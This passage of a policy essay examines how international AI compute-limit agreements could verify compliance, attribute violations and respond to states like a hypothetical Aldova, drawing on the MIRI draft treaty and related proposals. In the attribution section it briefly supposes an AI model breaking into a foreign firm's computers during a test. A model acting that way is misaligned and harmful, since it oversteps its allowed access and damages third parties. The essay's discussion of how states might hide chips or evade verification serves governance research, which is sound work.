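Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large uses of compute, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months:

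- Security features inside the chips could record what they do.
- Devices in the data centre could intercept the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use, for example, and help to show whether it fits the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes could give staff a protected way to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could gather evidence of their own.

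They think each method could eventually verify compliance on its own. For now, states could probably evade the three that rely on hardware, which still need substantial research. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Scher and Thiergart likewise write that most of their methods need years of research, though they think inspectors' physical access can often make up for missing technology.

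Most of these methods would show what happened to the chips but not why. A power meter gives the same reading whether a minister ordered a secret training run or an understaffed ministry failed to notice one. Staff are a better source on motive, because an engineer may have seen the order, or an official may have kept a rejected request for more inspectors.

The six methods are also less independent when a state refuses to cooperate. Foreign inspectors need permission to install devices and interview employees, so one refusal could block several methods. Intelligence agencies could keep collecting evidence without permission, but their governments may not want to share it with other members.

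A state could respect a limit on training compute and still allow a dangerous AI system. Negotiators often propose such limits because training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be, but as algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute. Even perfect verification would only establish that the state had kept to the limit. Similarly, whaling nations could have respected their quotas without saving the whales, because the quotas were too high.

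### Ambiguous signals

Suppose Aldova's register lists 10,000 chips, but inspectors find 9,700 in the building. The other 300 may have failed and gone to a scrapyard, an employee may have sold them, or the government may have moved them to a secret site. A gap in the work records might come from a power cut, faulty software or someone deleting evidence of a training run. A state with poor records would have many such gaps even if it never broke the limit.

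A refusal to admit inspectors is also hard to interpret. Data centres contain valuable trade secrets and may also do military work, so even an honest government has reasons to keep foreigners out. Baker and colleagues note that members could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has committed a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal as a procedural violation. The procedural rule seems safer as a starting point because members could respond to the refusal itself without claiming to know what was inside the building. The American and British governments made the mistake of claiming such knowledge about Iraq.

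Better technology could make a government's reasons for refusing clearer. Baker and colleagues focus on methods that keep models, data and code confidential. If such a method worked reliably and a government still rejected it, protecting trade secrets would no longer be a convincing reason. The government might still doubt that any device it required was safe, especially if a rival had made it, so members would have to let the government examine the device first.

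### Who broke the rule?

Inspectors may be sure that a banned training run took place and still not know which state is responsible. Suppose they find one in Aldova's data centre, where the cloud provider had rented the chips to a small company in a third country. That company was secretly working for Berent's government.

The provider knows who paid and how many chips they used, but perhaps not what they ran. Some chips have security features that hide a customer's code and data even from the provider. These features help protect honest customers, and similar ones could let inspectors check a model without stealing it. But they also make it harder for the provider to notice a violation. Aldova's ministry may know only what the provider reports.

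Under the law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Berent therefore broke the limit if it ordered the run, but proving this would probably take a witness, a payment record or an intercepted message. Aldova did not carry out the run, but it may have broken a separate duty to supervise its data centres. If the treaty required only a proper effort with the means available, Aldova may have met that duty.

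Sometimes an apparent violation may be an accident that no government ordered. For example, a model might break into a foreign firm's computers during a test, and the firm might trace the attack to the developer's servers and suspect the developer's government. The developer's records could show that the attack was an accident, if the developer kept them and was willing to share them with a foreign investigator.

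Negotiators can make attribution easier by giving each party its own duty. An agreement could require providers to identify the customers behind large orders, host states to license and inspect providers, and home states to answer for companies under their jurisdiction. A single banned run might then put Aldova in breach for poor supervision and Berent for ordering it, and a compliance body could judge the two separately.

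### States with large data centres and states without them

The largest AI data centres are in a few countries, above all the United States and China. Most states have no data centres as large as those Baker and colleagues want to monitor.

The main host states would find it hard to claim that they cannot count chips or hire inspectors. They could more plausibly say that spies stole a model's weights or that a company discovered a problem late. They also have the most to gain from a breach, because they could use hidden compute to gain a lead over their rivals. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The United States is not an unwilling state on this evidence, since there is no limit for it to break, but the same motive could remain after it signed a treaty.

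States without large data centres are more likely to lack the staff and money for their duties, but their failures are usually less dangerous because they do not have the chips for a frontier training run. Their likely problems are smuggled chips passing through their ports, local companies renting compute abroad and criminals using published models. Smuggling could still become serious if it supplied several hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so monitors might have to cover fairly small data centres.

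Concentrating compute in fewer countries would make verification easier, because fewer governments would have to take part. But other states would then depend on those few for compute, and so would have a reason to reject the agreement or buy chips illegally.

Aldova fits neither group well, because it has a large data centre but lacks the staff to supervise it. A state like this can be unable to comply while someone else uses its territory for a very dangerous breach. More states could end up in this position if companies keep building data centres wherever electricity is cheap.

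## How should an AI agreement respond to a state that fails to comply?

Aldova needs help because it has too few staff to supervise the large data centre it hosts. But any banned training run there may finish before help arrives. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 shows what an agreement might look like if negotiators worried mainly about such runs. Researchers at MIRI, an American organisation, want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, because they think it could lead to human extinction.

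### Five days to explain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². They would also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in facilities declared to the coalition. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025.

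If one member suspects another of breaking these rules, the procedure is fast:

1. The member notifies the suspected state, the head of the coalition's technical body and the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.
2. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and 5 days to clarify the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a similar reply.
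3. If the reply does not settle the matter, the council can examine the case and call for an inspection. The state must then let inspectors in within 24 hours.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or new restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

Protective actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. A state that takes one must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action. But in an emergency any member may act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the council, so an accused state could lose its five days.

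The draft also removes most questions about motive. If anyone trains an AI system beyond the limits without permission, members are to assume that the aim was superintelligence. They would assume this of a company that miscalculated the size of its training run just as they would of a secret military project. The assumption does not cover a state that merely has unregistered chips, though other members might see them as preparation for a banned run.

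The main reward for joining is access to chips. Members can normally buy them from one another, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. Members can also keep using their chips as long as monitors can verify what they are doing. Leaving is much harder than it was for Canada under the Kyoto Protocol. To leave, a state has to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its larger groups of chips, and it still faces protective actions afterwards.

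### Traces of assistance

None of the measures open to the council after a violation is a form of assistance. There are a few traces of it elsewhere in the text:

- Council members pay for the coalition's regular budget, so Aldova would not have to contribute to it.
- A country can ask for outside help to find the chips on its own territory.
- Members, especially the United States and China, help to put checks on AI research into practice.
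- An appendix on how the agreement might develop mentions pooled resources, which would let countries benefit from AI without running a full programme of their own.

None of these gives a struggling state a right to money or training, and none depends on why the state failed to comply. Negotiators could easily add such a right, since Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recognises the problem more directly. It proposes a global registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory onwards, and notes that countries with limited regulatory capacity may need international funding or technical support to check the registry. But it also suggests penalties for undeclared transfers and mismatched inventories of chip-making parts, ranging from loss of access to those parts to coordinated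 sanctions. A state with a weak regulator could incur these penalties just by keeping poor records.

### Milder and more automatic responses

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for findings that are suspicious but inconclusive. The verifying side could ask for clarification, then concentrate its checks on the suspect site or company. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive checks, such as letting more people inspect the code. In extreme cases it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.

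They also consider partial penalties, or full penalties imposed with some probability, to deter a state from building up a significant violation from many ambiguous ones. Suppose the full penalty is $10 million and members impose it after 30 per cent of ambiguous incidents. Ten incidents would then cost a state $30 million on average, whereas a rule that required proof might cost it nothing. But Aldova's poor records would also produce many ambiguous incidents, so it could pay as much as a state that cheats.

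*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), an older proposal, would act before any incident. It proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, as meeting standards for overseeing AI. States could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialised chips to them. One of its models was the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists have cost weak states foreign money even when they had agreed to reform. Trade restrictions could do the same to Aldova. Withholding chips until Aldova has a working regulator is easier to defend, because it prevents the problem without taking away income Aldova already has.

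Some of the enforcement could also happen inside the chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware for AI governance, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing. In one version, the processor only produces evidence, and governments decide how to respond. In another, the chip blocks any use that would break rules the members have agreed on, such as a limit on training, and changing those rules requires signatures from all or most members.

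Chips that enforce rules would help a state with few inspectors, since they would work the same way in Aldova as anywhere else. But a chip can enforce only rules it can check, and it cannot detect whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system intends to repair or exploit them. Inspectors would still have to look for tampering, and the technology is not ready yet.

### The case for assistance

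The MIRI draft would give governments a lot of administrative work. Each must find its larger groups of chips and send the coalition a register of them within 120 days, then update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and have outsiders supervise the destruction of broken ones. It also needs an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and can penalise those who break the rules. A government could fail to carry out several of these duties only because it lacked the staff, which sanctions would not provide.

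Assistance would also help keep membership wide. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover all countries, because developers would otherwise continue in those left out. The prospect of help would give weak states a reason to join and, as under the Montreal Protocol, to admit when they fail to comply. Foreign experts who came to provide training would also learn much about which chips were in the country.

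Legitimacy is another reason to pay for Aldova's inspectors. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China start as the only council members, and the council can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Aldova would have to obey rules that two much richer states could change, and those rules would mostly control a technology that the same two states had led in developing. Paying for the inspectors would make the bargain less one-sided, though Aldova would still have no vote.

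### The case for acting quickly

The argument for fast penalties is that a state might need little time to cheat. Scher and colleagues calculate how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations per run. The last column multiplies their figures by 100 to give the time for 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which a 2023 American order required developers to report a run.

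| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |

A state with 10,000 chips could break the limit four times in the five days it has to explain itself. If it had three months to reply, as the ozone committee allows, it could break the limit with about 130 chips. Penalties may also come too late to undo the harm, because once a model exists, someone can copy its weights and hide them.

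The limit in the draft is deliberately low, however. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected danger with the methods of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times as much computing in training as the limit allows. A run slightly above the limit would be a serious breach but probably not a catastrophe. The margin shrinks as methods improve, since the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year.

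The limit a treaty sets on training computation affects how long members can wait before responding to a breach. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals that would start regulating training anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower figure in less than a day, while 10,000 would need about twelve days to reach the higher one. A very low limit would turn small mistakes into breaches, and treating each one as an emergency would be unreasonable.

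A dishonest government can also gain time by claiming that it can't comply. Suppose Berent secretly controls 10,000 H100s and persuades the other members that its register will be accurate in a month. If the chips keep running, they can do enough computing in that month for about 25 runs at the limit, or a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ calculations. It is much safer for the other members to wait for evidence of Berent's motive if the chips are off.

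### When help spreads the technology

Equipment that cannot run on a banned solvent is safe to give to a state, because it can only reduce the solvent's use. Assistance with AI is harder to separate from the activity the agreement limits. People who learn to test a model for dangerous abilities also learn how to elicit them, and a computing centre built to check other people's training runs could also carry out its own.

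The risk depends on what members provide. The order below is a judgement, and negotiators could reasonably dispute the middle rows.

| Form of help | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Training customs officers, lawyers and inspectors | Very low | Ordinary vetting |
| Paying for registers, cameras and inspections | Very low, but a stolen register shows thieves where the chips are | Restricted access to the register |
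| Securing data centres | Low, but the same defences could hide a violation | Guaranteed access for inspectors |
| Training people to test models | Moderate | Testing the most dangerous abilities at a joint site |
| Remote use of a model | Moderate, because users may misuse it | Usage records and the power to cut off access |
| Supplying AI chips | High | Chips that enforce limits, or chips kept in another country |
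| Supplying equipment for making chips | Very high, because production could continue for years | Approval only in exceptional cases |

Scher and colleagues similarly distinguish chips from chip-making equipment. Their draft presumes that members may buy chips from one another, but requires the council's consensus for equipment. They treat the two differently because chips usually last only a few years, while a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

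The reward for joining is therefore a poor remedy for failing to comply. If Aldova cannot keep track of its chips, sending more would make the problem worse. Aldova may still need AI for its hospitals or schools, and members could meet that need by giving it remote use of a model that runs in a well-supervised data centre abroad. This is a weaker benefit than owning the chips, since the host could cut Aldova off in a political quarrel.

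Aarne and Petrie suggest a form of benefit-sharing that would leave the recipient less dependent. A state could receive a copy of a model that works only on secure chips. It could use the model privately, and the supplier could not take it back, but nobody could remove its safeguards or extract its weights. However, the protection has to hold on every chip, because an attacker might need to break into only one to steal the model.

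### Unregistered chips in Aldova

Suppose inspectors visit a warehouse in Aldova and find 1,000 running H100s that are missing from the national register. The ministry says the importer described them as ordinary servers and customs officers did not know the difference. The ministry may be telling the truth, or it may have helped hide the chips, or Berent may have rented them through a front company without Aldova's knowledge.

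In all these cases, the safest first step is for inspectors to have the chips switched off, seal the building, copy the records and look for any trained model. The MIRI draft already requires a state to switch off chips if monitors cannot verify their use, whatever the reason. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour per chip in one of their estimates. At that price, switching off 1,000 chips for a week would cost the owner $336,000 (1,000 chips × 168 hours × $2). Members could afford to repay that if the owner turned out to have done nothing wrong.

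How much time Aldova gets before the pause should depend on the danger:

- If there were only 100 chips, still in their boxes, the ministry could register them and have a few weeks to arrange supervision. Foreign trainers could help it do so.
- With 1,000 running chips, the pause should begin within a day or two, and outside inspectors should carry it out because Aldova has too few of its own.
- With 10,000 running chips, members should ask for the power to be cut the same day and hear explanations afterwards.
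- If inspectors found a model trained beyond the limit, switching off the chips would not be enough. They would also have to secure the weights and trace any copies, probably with help from the countries where the customers were based.

Members can do all of this without deciding who is to blame. A food agency takes a product off the shelves before it knows who contaminated it, and an AI agreement could treat unexplained chips similarly. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something close to this for dangerous models. They would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable, even if no one had acted in bad faith.

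The treaty would have to keep the decision to pause separate from any finding of non-compliance, and limit how long a pause lasts. Otherwise, a temporary pause could become a punishment that nobody had to justify. The treaty could state that a pause is not a finding of non-compliance, and that a state that agrees to one is not admitting fault. The pause could end after two weeks unless members renewed it. A separate panel could then work out why the chips were unregistered, giving Aldova enough time to find its import records.

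The ministry's response would also help show why Aldova had not complied. Aldova may lack the expertise to inspect 1,000 chips, but it can probably order the electricity company to disconnect a warehouse. If the ministry refused, the reason would have to be something other than a lack of expertise, such as a militia or a powerful owner keeping officials out.

### Chips that nobody can find

Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could let some chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and plausibly deny it. They propose chips that work only with a regularly renewed licence. Other members could then disable chips that inspectors cannot find. If Aldova reported that 300 chips had disappeared, the other members could refuse to renew the licences for those 300. This would stop the chips from working if Aldova had hidden them, and would cause it no loss if they had really disappeared.

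This would contain the danger without accusing Aldova of anything. It would also test Aldova's honesty, because a government that had truly lost its chips would have little reason to object. But most existing chips have no such licences, and whoever issued them would have great power over other countries' computing. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement through such devices.

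Better record-keeping would help expose cheating even without new chips. If 3 per cent of a country's chips normally disappear through theft and bad paperwork, 300 missing from 10,000 would not look suspicious. If foreign training and a better database reduced the normal rate to 0.1 per cent, members would expect about 10 to be missing, and 300 would need an explanation. Assistance to honest states would therefore make it harder for dishonest states to pass off diverted chips as ordinary losses.

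### When the violator is a great power

These measures are much easier to use against Aldova than against the United States or China. In the MIRI draft, the council needs consensus to order an inspection or take other active decisions, with no exception for a member under suspicion. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, a state under review by the ozone committee cannot help draft the recommendations about itself.

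The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China check each other using their own intelligence. Either could then take protective actions against the other without the council's approval. But a military strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war far worse than many of the breaches the strike was meant to stop.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that members cannot switch off one another's AI systems. Great powers would then face only minor material consequences for a violation, and the main restraint would be damage to their reputation. That restraint is stronger if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive lead may care little about its reputation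 with weaker trading partners.

Fear that an AI race would end in catastrophe could be a stronger restraint. Suppose that a great power values the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If being the first to cheat gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when there is no risk of catastrophe. A risk above about 11 per cent brings this below 1, so complying becomes the better choice. In a similar model, Aarne and Petrie find that a perceived risk of about 10 per cent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

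The result depends on what leaders believe and on how quickly the other side could respond. A leader who puts the risk at 2 per cent would still value cheating at about 1.10 and be tempted to break the agreement. Cheating first gains less if each side can detect it and resume its own programme at once. But if both sides rely on chips that enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the chips could build a longer lead while its rival was still bound by them.

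The two powers could also give each other control over part of their computing. Scher and colleagues mention mutual "killswitches" inside chips, and moving important data centres to third countries that could shut them down. Either measure would give members leverage over a great power. But each government would have to trust a rival not to cut off computing for its hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute, and few would accept that risk today.

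Withdrawal terms that a great power might follow could be more useful than strict terms it would ignore. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, while the MIRI draft requires twelve. It is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chips before leaving, as the MIRI draft also requires. A shorter notice period without that condition would give the other parties less formal protection, but it might persuade a government to announce its withdrawal instead of cheating in secret.

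A great power may also fail to comply without meaning to, for instance because a company hid a training run from its own government. Its rival could share the intelligence that revealed the run, and both could switch off a similar number of chips while investigators checked the records. Neither government would have to admit fault or fall behind the other during the pause. This would work only if both governments wanted the agreement to survive.
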